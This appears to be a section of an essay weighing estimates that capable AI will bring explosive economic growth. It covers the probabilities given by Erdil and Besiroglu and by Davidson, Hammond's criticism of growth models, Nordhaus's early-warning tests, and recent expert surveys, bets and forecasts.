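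An opposite error is harder to correct. Each rating is the chance that one objection blocks explosive growth, but two objections can block it together even if neither does alone. In the machine-worker calculation with updated costs, baseline growth is 54%. Depreciation alone lowers it to 41% if machines last six years, and a two-year construction delay alone lowers it to 33%. Together they lower it to 23%. Neither objection would count as decisive alone, so the formula for combining the nine ratings would miss their combined effect.

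### The overall verdict

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that, if AI able to do most or all tasks arrives this century, explosive growth is about as likely as not, which on their scale means a probability of 33–66%. They call a conditional probability below 20% unreasonably low. Davidson's estimate is 60%, so he nearly agrees with them about what would follow from capable AI, although his definition of explosive growth is stricter. He requires more than ten years of 30% growth in output per person, while Erdil and Besiroglu require only one year of 30% growth in total output.

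Erdil and Besiroglu also write that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are "about even". Unlike the conditional estimate, this one accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives. If the overall chance is 50% and the conditional chance is at most 66%, they must think such AI at least 76% likely this century. They say this view rests on other work on computing costs and do not defend it in the paper. Much of the gap between their 50% and Davidson's 30% therefore comes from forecasts about AI rather than from economics.

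### Can growth models support a probability?

Besiroglu debated explosive growth with the economist Matt Clancy in *The Great Inflection?*, published in Asterisk Magazine. Samuel Hammond makes a more radical criticism in the Foundation for American Innovation article on the limits to growth. He expects AI to speed up science and growth, perhaps dramatically, but can't imagine sustained growth of 30%. He calls the predictions "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics", because a small change in the returns to scale turns endless acceleration into a slowdown. Hammond was answering the 2023 version of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, but his criticism also applies to the 2024 revision, which keeps the main passages he attacks, including the 0.68 threshold and a comparison with China's growth.

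The criticism that accelerating growth is a knife-edge result is only partly fair. In their model, growth accelerates whenever returns to accumulable inputs exceed 0.68, which is a wide range. Constant growth is often more fragile. Davidson finds that many growth models produce it only if one parameter takes an exact value, and cites a proof by Growiec that this is true of a wide class of such models.

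Hammond has a better argument in doubting that estimates from today's economy will hold in one that changes so much. US research productivity has been halving every 13 years, and Hammond expects the returns to research to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. Increasing returns in one industry may also disappear in the economy as a whole. If a pizzeria keeps improving its methods, its customers will eventually prefer a hamburger, and its discoveries may not help much in making one. In some recent growth models, new products and firms absorb the gains from research in this way. Davidson found one such model, by Peretto, hard to believe because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population and implies that banning new firms would make output infinite.

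Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at 15%, half the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Hammond replies that China was catching up from a much lower base, and compares 30% growth in a rich country to accelerating a car from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds. China could copy technology and institutions that already existed elsewhere, so its record is better evidence of how fast people can build than of how fast a leading economy can reorganise. Hammond also doubts that present property rights and other institutions could survive such growth.

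A reader who shares Hammond's doubts can include them in the probability. Lowering Davidson's 80% confidence in the growth models to 30%, while keeping the 25% risk of a bottleneck, reduces the chance of explosive growth given capable AI from 60% to about 23%. That is still slightly above the figure Erdil and Besiroglu call unreasonable. To get to 1%, the reader would need to be almost certain that the models fail, and Hammond's evidence that economists understand growth poorly is a poor basis for certainty in either direction.

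### Looking for early signs

If explosive growth were coming, signs of it might already be visible in the data. William Nordhaus (2021) proposed seven tests of whether information technology is leading to such growth. According to Davidson's summary, the tests look for patterns in US productivity, wages, capital's share of income, and the price and quantity of capital. Five of the seven suggested that the economy was not heading for explosive growth. The other two suggested that it was, but not until around 2100. Data for information technology alone were slightly more favourable to the idea, though the growing share of computers and software in the capital stock still implied that explosive growth was more than a century away.

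Nordhaus's data end in 2014, and later figures are mixed. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, whereas an explosion would involve a rise. But spending on AI chips has risen sharply since 2023. Davidson suggested that fast growth in a small industry such as machine learning might be the first sign of an explosion, but acknowledged that many small industries grow quickly for a time without ever affecting the world's growth rate.

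Davidson also finds that, in a Cobb–Douglas model with the usual estimate of research returns, growth accelerates without limit once capital's share of income passes 75% in both production and research. The share was about 40%, after rising 5% in twenty years. Even if that 5% means percentage points, the share would take another 140 years to reach 75% at the same pace. Davidson's comment that it could do so by the end of the century therefore requires the trend to speed up.

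These results persuaded Davidson to lower his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but not for 2050–2100. That seems right, because the national accounts would give little warning of an explosion that began in research. A failed test is therefore good evidence that no explosion has begun, but poor evidence that a future invention won't start one.

### Recent forecasts

Economists have long given much lower probabilities. In a survey that Christensen and colleagues published in 2018, no expert gave more than a 10% chance that growth in world output per person would average above 6% a year until 2100. Their answers fit a bell curve centred on 2.1%, which implies far less than a 1% chance of explosive growth. Davidson objects that the experts saw only data since 1900, that the survey did not mention AI, and that the experts rated their own expertise at six out of ten.

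The question about averages can also miss short periods of explosive growth. If growth is 2% a year for seventy years and 30% a year for the other ten, the eighty-year average is about 5%. If growth is 30% in a single year and 2% in the rest, the average is 2.3%. An expert could therefore have expected explosive growth, as Erdil and Besiroglu define it, and still given a conventional answer.

More recent surveys cover AI, but not always growth rates. The Financial Times questioned 94 economists in October 2026. According to *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years. An economist could hold that view while expecting either an extra half a percentage point of growth or growth of 30%.

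A bet described in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives a more specific number. It is on whether US output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within one year by the end of 2033. Arnold Kling, whose newsletter discussed the bet, read the odds as four to one against, or a probability of 20%. However, the odds reflect only two bettors' views, and someone who expects everyone to be much richer if they win may ask for better odds. The bet also covers only the US, and its growth threshold is half the explosive rate.

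Moll and Imas doubt that growth will pass 10% in the next 10–15 years. They explicitly make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their forecast does not contradict Davidson's. They also note that Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

Erdil later gave dates for the AI itself in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). He put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, producing AI better than any human expert, at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Neither figure is a forecast of GDP. A median of 2040 means a 50% chance of full automation by then. Multiplying that by the 33–66% from the 2024 paper gives a 17–33% chance of full automation by 2040 that leads to explosive growth at some point this century. The growth could come years after the automation, while companies build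 enough machines to use it, so even with these figures, Moll and Imas could still be right about the next 10–15 years.
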